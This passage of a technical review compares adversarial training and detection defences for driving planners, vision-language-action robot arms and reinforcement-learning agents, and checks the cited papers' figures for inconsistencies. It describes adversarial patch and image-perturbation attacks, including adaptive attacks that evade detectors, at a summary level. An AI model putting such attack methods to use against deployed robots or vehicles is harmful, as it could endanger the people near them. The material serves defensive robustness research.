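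N is the number of modules. The method divides each module's latest loss by the one before it, and z_j is the number of standard deviations by which module j's ratio exceeds the average ratio of all modules. A module whose loss falls more slowly than the others gets more weight. With five modules, the largest α is always at least six times the smallest. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that the weights of the planning, tracking and mapping modules ended between 0.98 and 1.02, which the formula could hardly produce. Their program may differ from the published description.

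Adversarial training of UniAD took a full day per pass through the data, so the researchers started from the already trained standard model and made only three passes. They tested the models offline on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The planning error in the table is the average distance in metres, over the next three seconds, between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. AutoAttack is a standard package of strong attacks.

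| Model and training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, standard | 1.08 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, conventional adversarial (four kinds) | 1.38–1.46 | 1.99–2.28 | 2.15–2.68 |
| UniAD, module-wise | 1.28 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| VAD, standard | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| VAD, conventional adversarial (four kinds) | 1.14–1.28 | 1.20–1.33 | 1.42–1.48 |
| VAD, module-wise | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.24 |

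Conventional adversarial training raised UniAD's error on unaltered images by 28–35% and usually lowered its error under the stronger attacks. The module-wise method raised the error on unaltered images by only 19% and protected better than conventional training against every attack except the single-step FGSM.

Conventional adversarial training made VAD perform worse, with or without an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of training against six attacks, and the standard model had the lower error in 23 of the 24 combinations. The module-wise method reduced VAD's error under every attack, but by at most 0.11 m, and it increased the error by 0.35 m when there was no attack. They report a reduction of 0.58 m for VAD, which doesn't match their own table.

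These drawbacks are hard to compare with those in VISTA because the size of the perturbations is unclear. The limit was 0.2 in the tests and 0.8 for the images in training, with no unit given. The researchers also tried a training limit of 3.2, so the colour values cannot have run from 0 to 1. If the unit is one colour step, the test perturbations were too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store. If it is the standard deviation of the colour values, often a little under 60 steps, the test limit was about 12 steps.

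### Attacks that lower the error

VAD with module-wise training had a planning error of 1.08 m without an attack and 0.89 m under PGD. Perturbations computed on a standard VAD lowered the error further, to 0.73 m, and those computed on a standard UniAD lowered it to 0.72 m. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so the worst-case error can't be lower than the error without an attack. These attacks must therefore have missed the worst case by a wide margin, at least for the planned path.

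One likely reason is that the attacks were not designed specifically to increase planning error. During training, the perturbations increase the sum of all the modules' losses. If the test attacks did the same, they could raise that sum by corrupting the lane map, even if the planned path happened to move closer to the human driver's. A result for the standard VAD also suggests this. PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM, but five steps of PGD raised the model's planning error to 0.93 m, while a single step of FGSM raised it to 0.96 m.

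A mismatch of goals can explain why an attack does little harm, but it is odd for an attack to improve planning by a third on average. The tests with and without an attack may have differed in some other way, or a number in the table may be wrong. UniAD's results also seem inconsistent. With module-wise training, its error under PGD is 1.72 m in the main results but 1.23 m in a later experiment that seems to use the same settings.

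Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that perturbs the inputs to all the modules to maximise planning error. Module-wise training reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies an error of about 6 m for the standard model and 2.5 m for the defended one. AutoAttack had raised the standard model's error to only 2.55 m. Part of the difference probably comes from access to the internal signals, which an attacker who can alter only the camera images lacks. Still, a test that measures planning error should include an image attack that directly maximises it.

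### From planning error to driving score

The researchers then let both models drive in CARLA. They computed one fixed noise pattern from CARLA images and added it to every camera image during the drive. CARLA's driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table compares these scores with the offline errors under perturbations computed on a standard model of the same design.

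| Model | Offline error, no attack | Offline error, attack | CARLA score, no attack | CARLA score, attack | CARLA score, attack, module-wise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 1.93 m | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 0.73 m | 0.79 m | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The two tests gave opposite results on which standard model is more vulnerable. Offline, the attack raised UniAD's error by 79% and VAD's by only 8%. In CARLA, UniAD lost 4% of its score and VAD lost 32%, so anyone who had used the offline results to choose the safer model would have chosen the one that lost more in CARLA. The reversal could have several causes, because the two tests used different attacks and images, and there is only one score for each setting.

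The closed-loop benefit of module-wise training is also uncertain. The paper's results table gives VAD's score under attack as 35.39 after the training, which would recover most of the score lost to the attack, but the text gives 26.87, which would be almost no recovery. Under attack, the defended UniAD had a 27.41% success rate in emergency braking, nearly twice the standard model's 14.54% without an attack. The defended model's success rate with traffic signs is also exactly 27.41%, so one of the two numbers may be a copying error.

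Zhang and colleagues did not report how the defended models drive in CARLA without an attack, and did not test conventional adversarial training there. It is therefore unknown how much adversarial training worsens either planner's closed-loop driving when there is no attack. The defended UniAD scored 38.86 with noise, 0.56 points below the undefended model without noise. The defence alone could lower the score by more than that, because other CARLA tests show that noise can raise a driving score.

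### Why planning error is a poor guide

Without an attack, VAD had the lower planning error offline, yet UniAD had the higher score in CARLA. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that UniAD also scored higher in another closed-loop test, which replayed 500 recorded traffic scenes and used an image generator to produce the camera views. UniAD scored 0.683 out of 1 and VAD 0.615. When the researchers steered a nearby vehicle along paths likely to cause a collision, the scores fell to 0.356 and 0.340. These results only mildly support ranking UniAD above VAD, because UniAD detected objects about half as well in the generated images as in real ones, and the generated images may have hurt VAD's performance more or less than UniAD's.

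UniAD and VAD are only two models, too few to measure a correlation, so the best evidence is still the weak correlation that Codevilla and colleagues found among the better of their simpler driving networks. Those networks output a steering angle, but the planning error of UniAD and VAD has weaknesses similar to those of steering error, and some of its own.

Planning error counts every metre equally, whatever its direction. If the human driver goes straight past a parked van, a plan that keeps to the same line but lags 1 m behind and a plan that runs 1 m to the side both have an error of 1 m, though the first is harmless and the second may hit the van. The measure also treats the human's path as the only correct one, so it penalises a planner for being careful and braking earlier than the human did.

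Averaging also hides rare failures. If a planner is off by 0.7 m in 99% of scenes and by 10 m in the rest, its average error is 0.79 m. A planner that is always off by 0.9 m scores worse, although it may never hit anything. As in any offline test, the planner also never has to recover from its own errors. Adversarial training could improve or worsen any of these properties without changing the average much.

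### Errors that the rest of the agent absorbs

The networks in VISTA controlled the steering directly. Most agents written for CARLA have other components between the network and the wheels, and these can change how a network's error affects the car's motion. Recent tests of such agents used networks without adversarial training, but they show which kinds of error still affect the car's motion.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three publicly available agents: TCP, NEAT and Rails. They optimised printed patterns against each agent's image network and placed them in the simulated town, without interfering with the agent's other components. Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three agents. For TCP, the attack succeeded in all three trials, while a pattern of random noise had no such effect.

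Steering attacks on TCP and NEAT failed at first, even though the patterns misled the networks. Both networks predict a series of points for the car to follow. If these points lead too far from the next GPS target on the route, a rule discards them and steers the car towards the target. A controller then converts the chosen direction into a steering command, based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. When Wong and colleagues replaced the network's direction with a constant left turn, the cars stayed in their lane. TCP left its lane only after the researchers switched off its rule. NEAT kept to its lane under the pattern attack even without the rule, probably because of its controller. The researchers calculate that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

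The same rule would probably catch some of the errors that adversarial training causes. If a network trained at ε = 1 misjudges a bend in autumn, the rule could use GPS to detect that the planned path leaves the route. VISTA's crash counts may therefore overstate the danger for a complete agent. But the rule only helps with errors that take the car off the route, and it may interfere when the car has to swerve around an obstacle.

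The agents had no comparable check against needless stops, and the closed loop makes this error worse. A car that stops in front of a misleading pattern keeps receiving the same image, so the network keeps making the same mistake, whereas a car that steers slightly wrong usually moves on to a different view. Similarly, the controller in the scalar loop repeatedly returned the machine to the one position whose image it misread.

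### Safety controllers and the cost of caution

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, Interfuser and Transfuser, that combine cameras with laser scanners. Only Interfuser has a safety controller that can restrict the network's commands. Both drove a 1,130 m route in dense traffic while the researchers blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, or inserted faint patterns that make object detectors register objects that aren't there.

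The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for every violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. With ghost-object patterns of up to 8 colour steps in every frame, it completed the route but had five collisions and ran a red light, scoring 5.4. Interfuser scored 50 under the same attack. Sahu and colleagues attribute the difference to Interfuser's safety controller, although the two agents also differ in other ways. Under continuous blur, the agents scored 0.1 and 1.5.

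Without an attack, Interfuser broke no rules but was so cautious that its needless stops made it run out of time after 74% of the route, for a score of 74. Under three of the nine kinds of electromagnetic interference, it finished the route without a violation and scored 100, possibly because the interference suppressed some of those stops. In several other tests, it finished the route but ran one red light and scored 70. Because opposite faults, such as driving too slowly and running a red light, can produce similar scores, a developer comparing a standard and an adversarially trained network should look at violations and completed distance separately.

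The extreme case was Transfuser with the strongest interference in every frame. It got stuck after about 3 m without committing any violations, so the drive would be perfect if judged only by its number of violations.

Transfuser collided with other road users or objects twice even when the researchers blurred only one frame in eleven, or about two per second. However, they seem to have run each setting only once, and some scores don't change consistently with how often frames were attacked. With ghost-object patterns of up to 4 colour steps, for example, Transfuser scored 23 when the attack affected every frame, 1 when it affected every fourth frame and 60 when it affected every eleventh.

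Sahu and colleagues propose leaving the driving network unchanged and adding a detector for altered images, so that the car could switch to a backup controller. This would avoid the loss of accuracy from adversarial training as long as the detector raised no alarm. In their test, the detector classified all 4,450 samples correctly, including 1,780 unaltered ones. But it had been trained on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, and none of the attacks were designed to fool it. Zero false alarms in 1,780 samples is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 0.17%. At 20 frames per second, that would be about two false alarms a minute, and if each one triggered a safe halt, the car would be as useless as one driven by an overcautious network.

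## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models

Tests on robot arms provide the best evidence that adversarial training can leave ordinary behaviour almost intact. A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", to arm movements. Most of these tests use OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT or π0, which have billions of parameters. The largest network in the VISTA driving tests had 7.7 million.

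A vision-language-action model has three main parts. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of vectors, called features, that describe its regions. A language encoder does the same for the words of the instruction, and a language-model backbone combines both lists to produce an action. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, call adversarial training of the whole model "practically prohibitive" because of the data and computing it needs. They add that it can substantially degrade task performance, though they did not test this. Other researchers have therefore adversarially trained only the visual encoder.

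### Fine-tuning the visual encoder

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) defend against adversarial patches. The attacker can change only a small patch of the image, here 50 by 50 pixels out of 224 by 224 (5% of the area), but can give it any colours. The researchers choose these colours with their own attack, EDPA, which changes the encoder's features as much as possible and disrupts how those features match the instruction.

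The defence starts with a copy of the original encoder E₀ and adjusts its weights to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|_2^2 \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here v is a clean image, v⊕δ is the same image with a patch δ pasted on it, and E is the encoder being trained. Both terms have the same target, the original encoder's features for the clean image. The left term keeps E's features for the clean image close to that target, and the right term does the same for the patched image. Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the terms equal weight.

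The encoder trains for 50,000 steps while the attack keeps improving the patch. The patch restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder trains on many different patches at all stages of optimization.

If both terms reached zero on every image, the backbone would receive the same features as before, so the arm would move as before, with or without a patch. In practice some error remains. The objective doesn't include actions, so it penalizes a feature error that makes the gripper miss a handle no more than an equally large one that changes nothing. It also uses recorded images, so it doesn't constrain the features in places the arm reaches only through its own mistakes.

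### The cost for OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, which uses one camera, in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, which has the longest tasks. The tests are closed-loop because the arm's movements determine the next images it receives. Each failure rate in the study is an average over 1,500 episodes.

The table gives the failure rates without a patch. It includes a second measurement of the original model, from the study by Zhang and colleagues that introduced a rival defence, *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (SARF).

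| Suite | Original, Xu and colleagues | Original, Zhang and colleagues | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% | 14.2% | 17.9% |
| Object | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 26.9% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| Long | 48.1% | 46.2% | 49.0% |
| Average | 25.3% | 23.2% | 26.8% |

Xu and colleagues report that the defence raised failures by 1.6 percentage points on average (their table gives 1.5). The average includes increases of 3.8 points on Spatial and 5.3 on Object, and a decrease of 4.1 on Goal. The decrease may come from an unusually poor baseline, since Zhang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 20.8% for the original model on Goal. Against the baselines from Zhang and colleagues, failures rise on every suite, by 3.6 points on average. Zhang and colleagues probably didn't measure the fine-tuned encoder again, since their figures for it match those of Xu and colleagues to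 the decimal.

In return, the average failure rate under EDPA patches fell from 100% to 66%. Fine-tuning also helped against a patch that wasn't optimised. A square of random noise raised the original model's failure rate to 47%, but the fine-tuned model failed only 27% of the time with it, almost as low as its rate without a patch. Fine-tuning might therefore help even without an attacker if ordinary clutter disturbs the original encoder in the same way as noise, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

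### Two cameras and adaptive attacks

OpenVLA-OFT takes input from a fixed main camera, a wrist camera and the arm's joint readings. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model's encoder with the method of Xu and colleagues and ran 500 episodes in each condition. The table gives the success rates.

| Condition | Goal, original | Goal, fine-tuned | Long, original | Long, fine-tuned |
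|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Patch in main camera | 88.8% | 97.0% | 68.4% | 86.8% |
| Patch in wrist camera | 61.4% | 96.2% | 48.2% | 90.8% |
| Patches in both cameras | 22.2% | 96.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Adaptive patches in both cameras | 22.2% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 43.8% |

Without a patch, the fine-tuned model failed in four more episodes than the original on Goal and three more on Long. Chance could easily produce such differences. If the episodes are independent, the results are consistent with anything from a slight improvement to a true loss of about 3 points on Goal and 4 on Long.

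The study's results for other models suggest that fine-tuning does cause a small loss. It lowered clean success on both suites for all three models, by 2.0 and 2.8 points for OpenVLA and by 1.6 and 2.4 points for π0.

The defence looks much weaker against an adaptive attack. For the first four conditions, Zhang and colleagues optimised the patches against the original model. They then optimised new patches against the fine-tuned model, again using 50,000 steps, which cut its success rate on Long from 85.2% to 43.8%. The original model's score is the same in both rows because its patches were already optimised against it.

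Even 43.8% may be too optimistic, because the adaptive attack optimised the patch for each camera separately, although the policy combines both views. Its objective was also to change the features rather than to make the task fail. An attack that optimised both patches together for task failure might do more damage.

### Protection against other kinds of patches

Training against one kind of patch may give no protection against another. The study that introduced SARF also introduced AGSD, an attack that targets the model's attention weights, which determine how much each image region contributes to an output. An AGSD patch shifts the weights used to compute the arm's actions toward itself. It also disturbs the features, as EDPA does.

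On the Goal suite, OpenVLA with the encoder defence of Xu and colleagues succeeded in 60.4% of episodes under EDPA patches but in only 2.8% under AGSD patches. With SARF, it succeeded in 74.6% and 73.0%. (The 60.4% is far above the 26.1% that Xu and colleagues found for the same defence and suite. The studies may have optimised their patches against different versions of the model.)

SARF also changes only the visual encoder, but its training objective has three terms:

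- An anchoring term keeps the features close to the original encoder's features.
- An attention term makes the attention weights behind each action match those of the original model on the clean image.
- A geometric term preserves the similarities between image regions that matter for the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues removed these terms one at a time and tested the results on Spatial. Without the attention term, failures under AGSD rose from 17.0% to 87.5%. Without the anchoring term, failures with no patch rose from 14.4% to 31.6%, more than twice the original model's 14.2%. Encoder fine-tuning therefore depends on the anchoring term, which holds the encoder to its old behaviour, to keep failures without a patch near the original rate.

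With all three terms, SARF raised the average clean failure rate from 23.2% to 23.5%, well within the variation between runs. Its average failure rate under AGSD patches optimised against the defended model was 28.6%. These are the best figures for any fine-tuning defence discussed here, but the same research group designed the defence, the attack and both evaluations. The adaptive attack also kept the AGSD objective, so it didn't target weaknesses specific to SARF.

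Protecting a model against patches may not protect it against non-visual disturbances either. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025) tested models with 17 kinds of disturbance to images, instructions, surroundings and actions. Disturbed actions did the most harm, and models hardened against visual disturbances gained no robustness to the other kinds. The paper's method, RobustVLA, therefore trains the model against worst-case noise in its actions and requires consistent actions when the input changes without changing the task. The finding about visual disturbances agrees with the control theory above, where training a vision system against false measurements did not prepare the controller for pushes on the machine.

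### Moving a defence to another task

The encoder objective contains no actions, so a defence learned on one task might work on another. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the original encoder's weights from the fine-tuned ones to get an update vector Δ. They then added the vector from one suite to a model for another, without further training.

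Adding the Spatial update to the OpenVLA-OFT models for Goal and Long raised their success under patches in both cameras from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long. Clean success fell by 4.2 points on Goal and 3.0 on Long, more than it did with a defence trained for the task itself.

Averaging the Spatial and Object updates worked worse on Goal than either update alone. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.09, so their average is shorter than they are. Its length was 7.84, while the originals averaged 10.60. The researchers therefore stretched the average back to that length:

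$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \frac{10.60}{7.84}\,\bar\Delta \approx 1.35\,\bar\Delta$$

This raised success under patches to 95.4% on Goal and 79.4% on Long. Clean success stayed at 97.2% on Goal and fell by 0.8 points on Long. Stretching the average by a factor of 2 instead reduced clean success to 86.4% on Goal and 76.8% on Long. With the factor chosen by the same rule, other models lost more clean success, with drops of 4.8 points for OpenVLA on Goal and 5.2 points for π0 on Long.

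These transfers make it easier to defend many tasks, but the defence can still fail against patches it was not trained on. OpenVLA models with updates trained against EDPA patches succeeded in at most 2% of episodes when attacked with AGSD patches.

### Printed patches on physical arms

The hardware trials with a PiPER tabletop arm used printed patches, and each task's result is based on 100 attempts. The SARF trials covered picking and placing, opening a drawer and stacking. The transfer study used π0 and added a longer task.

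| Trials | Original, no patch | Original, patch | Encoder defence of Xu and colleagues, patch | Newer defence, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARF, 3 tasks | 72.0% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% (SARF) |
| Transfer study, 4 tasks | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% | 45.8% (borrowed update) |

Neither study reports how often a defended arm succeeds without a patch. The results under attack still put an upper limit on how much each defence lowers that success rate, because a patch designed to cause failures is unlikely to help the arm. The arm with SARF should therefore succeed at least about 65% of the time without a patch, a loss of at most about 7 points, though sampling error could double that figure. By the same reasoning, the encoder defence in the transfer study could lower success by up to almost 20 points, far more than the simulations suggest.

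### Reliance on one camera

Models with several cameras may also suffer from a failure called view collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen that describes it in adversarial training of such models. The name suggests that the policy comes to depend on one camera and neglects the others.

Adversarial training could cause this. If an attack often corrupts the main camera, a policy can lower its training loss by giving that camera less weight, even if it then misses things that only the main camera shows. Fine-tuning only the encoder leaves less room for such a shift, because the backbone that combines the views stays fixed and the objective holds each view's clean features to their original values.

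Vision-language-action models already rely heavily on one camera without adversarial training. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), π0 succeeded in 92.5% of episodes with both cameras, 48.8% with only the wrist camera and 7.6% with only the third-person camera. Five of the six models in the comparison were more sensitive to disturbances of the wrist view. A test for collapse would have to compare the effect of removing each camera before and after adversarial training.

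*When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026) compared training that varies each camera's appearance independently with training that varies all cameras together, in both cases without an attacker. Masking the wrist camera lowered policies' success by about 56 points, and varying the cameras independently changed that drop by only about 1 point (90% interval −4.6 to 2.7). Variation between views therefore didn't shift the reliance on the wrist camera, but it puts much less pressure on a policy than an attack optimised to mislead it.

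The fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT model did well with a patch in either camera's view, but the results are inconclusive because each patch covered only a small part of that view.

### Detecting patches without changing the policy

A detector can leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene only when something looks wrong. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) detect attacks by comparing the camera image with readings from the arm's joint sensors, which a patch can't alter. They noticed that patches that work across many tasks usually disturb the encoder's representation of the arm, for example by producing arm-like features at the patch's location.

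The detector works in three steps. It computes from the joint readings and the camera's calibration where the arm should appear in the image. It then gives each image region k a weight π_k according to how closely its features resemble those of the arm, with weights that add up to 1. Finally, it combines these weights with the distance d_k from each region to the arm's expected position:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

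D is zero if all the weight lies on the arm, and about 32 pixels if a patch 100 pixels away receives 10% of the weight. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the regions outside the arm that contribute most to D and blocks them from the encoder's attention, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a fixed limit.

In LIBERO, the defence left OpenVLA's average clean success at 68.0% and lowered π0's from 92.0% to 91.8%. Each average comes from 400 episodes, so a loss of several points could have gone undetected. The design is a better reason to expect little loss, because the arm's commands stay the same unless there is an alarm. A false alarm also does less harm here than in the driving system that would switch to a backup controller, since it only hides part of one image.

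Under eight kinds of attack, OpenVLA's average success rate was below 5% without the defence and between 60% and 65% with it. When Wang and colleagues had a physical arm place a toy duck in a bowl, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch, 5 with a patch, and 16 with both the patch and the defence.

They also optimised patches to mislead the arm while keeping D low. The more weight they gave to avoiding detection, the less harm the patches did, until the patches were hardly worse than random noise. This is encouraging, but they tested only one base attack on one suite. A patch that changes only how the model represents the target object could leave D unchanged, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop such attacks. The method also depends on accurate camera calibration, so a knock to the camera could cause false alarms.

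The success rates don't show whether detection is better than fine-tuning, because the baselines differ too much. The original OpenVLA succeeded in 73% of Object episodes in this study and in 88% in the study by Xu and colleagues. That 15-point gap is several times larger than the drop in success rate caused by either defence.

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) look for the attack inside the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal signals into separate components, and find one component that responds strongly to patches. Their defence suppresses that component only when a simple classifier detects an attack. They stress that timing matters because unnecessary intervention can disturb normal behaviour.

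*CertVLA* (2026) provides a guarantee instead of detecting attacks. It repeatedly masks parts of the image and compares the resulting actions. If the comparison succeeds, the method certifies that the chosen actions lie within a set distance of a prediction made with the attack fully masked. The certificate doesn't guarantee that this prediction is right, and a mask that hides the attack may also hide the object. Wang and colleagues note that the method is slow because it runs the large model several times for each decision.

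### A surgical policy trained against whole-image changes

Adversarial training did far more damage in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The task was to pick up a piece of foam from a soft model of flesh and drop it into a container, using the research version of a da Vinci surgical robot. The policy, ACT, is much smaller than a vision-language-action model and learned from 80 demonstrations. The attacks altered the whole image, either by changing every pixel slightly or by shifting the brightness and contrast.

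The training objective was the usual imitation loss plus a penalty for how far an attack could move the policy's action from its action on the clean image. Jin and colleagues tried penalty weights of 1, 3 and 6 and kept 1 because larger weights reduced clean performance even more. They ran ten trials in each condition.

| Attack | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
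| One fixed pattern for all images | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| PGD on each image | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Brightness and contrast changes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten trials are few, but if both policies were equally good, a gap as large as nine against three would occur only about 2% of the time. The adversarially trained policy also did worse than the standard policy under the fixed pattern, even though its training included that attack. Compressing the images as JPEG files raised success under the fixed pattern to 8 of 10.

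Most failures of the adversarially trained policy came from imprecise grasping. This would be expected if training had made the policy less sensitive to small differences in the image, but the researchers didn't measure sensitivity.

### Do the results for arms overturn the earlier verdict?

The robot and driving studies of 2021 and 2022 concluded that adversarial training was a net loss. One way to compare this verdict with the newer results is to ask how often attacks must happen before the defence pays off. Suppose it lowers clean success by a and raises success under attack by b. If a share q of all episodes is attacked and every failure is equally bad, the defence helps on balance when

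$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

For OpenVLA-OFT on Long, the defence lowers the success rate by 0.6 points without an attack and raises it by 33.8 points under adaptive patches. It therefore raises overall success if more than 1.7% of episodes are attacked. If the true clean loss is 4 points, which is consistent with the data, the threshold is about 11%. For the surgical policy, the defence lowers clean success by 60 points and raises success under PGD by 20, so more than three quarters of operations would have to be attacked for it to raise overall success. Under the other two attacks on that policy, the defence doesn't raise overall success at any attack rate.

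The type of attack probably explains much of this contrast. Suppose twenty regions of an image each give an estimate of a cup's position. A patch that covers 5% of the image corrupts one estimate, and the median of the twenty hardly moves. An encoder can similarly learn to discount the corrupted region and stay sensitive to the rest of the image. But a whole-image attack can shift all twenty estimates slightly in the same direction, and no way of combining them removes the shift. The network's only defense is to respond less to small differences, including those caused by real movement. The earlier studies of camera networks used whole-image changes, so success against patches doesn't refute them.

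Model size and pretraining may also matter, but no experiment here separates their effects from that of the attack type. The surgical policy was smaller, was trained on little data and had no original encoder to preserve. A fairer test would use Xu and colleagues' objective to fine-tune the encoder of OpenVLA-OFT or π0 against whole-image changes, then measure clean success on the same tasks.

The clean tests of the fine-tuned arms also took place in familiar scenes. The arms lost less than one point there, but they could still have a weakness like that of the VISTA networks trained at ε = 1, which crashed often only in unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues checked their detector on versions of LIBERO with changed lighting and backgrounds, and the same versions could be used to test the arms for this weakness.

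Success rates also don't measure how the arm moved. An arm that puts the bowl on the plate has completed the task, even if it knocked over a glass on the way or gripped the bowl hard enough to crack it. If fine-tuning made movements rougher without causing more failures, none of the LIBERO results would show it. Researchers could detect such changes by recording contact forces, collisions and the distance from the original model's path in the simulations they already run.

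## Training against attacks on long-run performance

Most of the attacks described so far are designed to cause the largest error on a single image. In a control loop, that error may be harmless, while a smaller one leads to a crash seconds later. Some researchers therefore train controllers against an adversary that worsens the result of a whole run. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a reward after each action. Training maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, weighted by a discount factor γ so that later rewards count less. If γ is 0.99, each step's reward is weighted 1% less than the previous step's.

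### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined a decision process in which an adversary alters only what the agent observes. The true state s stays untouched. The agent sees a false state ŝ, which the adversary picks from a set B(s) of permitted alternatives, such as all images within one colour step of the true one. If the agent's policy π gives each action a the probability π(a|ŝ), its return under the worst adversary satisfies

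$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The action depends on the false state ŝ, but the reward R and the probability p of each next state s′ depend on the true state. Since the right-hand side includes the worst return from s′, the minimizing alteration can be one that doesn't reduce the immediate reward but greatly reduces later rewards.

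A small example from the paper, with three states and two actions, shows why such problems are hard to solve. One action earns a point in state 1, and the other earns a point in states 2 and 3. Without an adversary, the best agent has a return of 100. If the adversary may show any state in place of any other, it can make this agent choose the wrong action every time, which reduces the return to zero.

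An agent that chooses its action by coin flip at each step has a return of 50 whatever it observes. An agent that always takes the second action has a return of 100 from states 2 and 3, but zero from state 1, where that action leaves it stuck. No policy matches the better of these two agents in every state, so no policy is best from every state. Both agents resist the adversary only because they ignore their input, as does a gesture network that classifies every image as "idle".

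Zhang and colleagues also proved a link between single actions and whole runs. If V is the return without an adversary, then

$$\max_s \big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}$$

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest change the alteration can make to the probability of any set of actions, and R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. If no permitted alteration changes the agent's behaviour, the agent loses nothing. Otherwise the bound is usually too loose to be a useful guarantee, though it does give a reason to train for steady actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although the return can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no alteration shifts the action probabilities by more than about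 half a percentage point.

### How SA-DQN works

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the return from taking action a now and acting well afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. SA-DQN, the version by Zhang and colleagues for state-adversarial problems, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

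Here a* is the action that the network prefers on the unaltered image, and c is a small positive margin. Training repeats four steps on batches of images from earlier play:

1. Find a* for each image.
2. Search the permitted alterations for the one that raises another action's value furthest above that of a*, or closest to it. PGD can do this search, or a proven upper bound can replace it.
3. Add the resulting gap to the ordinary DQN loss, which measures how far Q(s, a) is from the reward received plus the discounted value of the next image.
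4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Suppose that on the worst altered image, a* has a value of 4.9 and another action has a value of 5.1. The agent would switch to the other action, and the penalty is the difference, 0.2. Training lowers the penalty until a* leads by at least c on every permitted image, after which the penalty has no further effect.

Although the theory concerns whole runs, the attack in step 2 is designed only to change the current action. In Pong, it works the same way whether the puck is about to pass the paddle or is moving away from it.

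### Game scores with and without an attack

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on Atari video games, with the screen image as input and an attack budget of one colour step. The table gives average scores over 50 plays of each game, first without an attack and then under PGD. Pong scores can range from −21 to 21.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
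| Attacks on half of the training frames | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| SA-DQN with PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| SA-DQN with proven bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

Simply attacking the agent while it learned made it play worse without an attack and gave it no resistance, as had happened with the 2021 gesture network at ε = 2. SA-DQN kept nearly all of the ordinary score in Pong and BankHeist. In Freeway, training with proven bounds gave full protection but lowered the ordinary score of 34 by 4 points, while training with PGD barely lowered the score but gave only partial protection.

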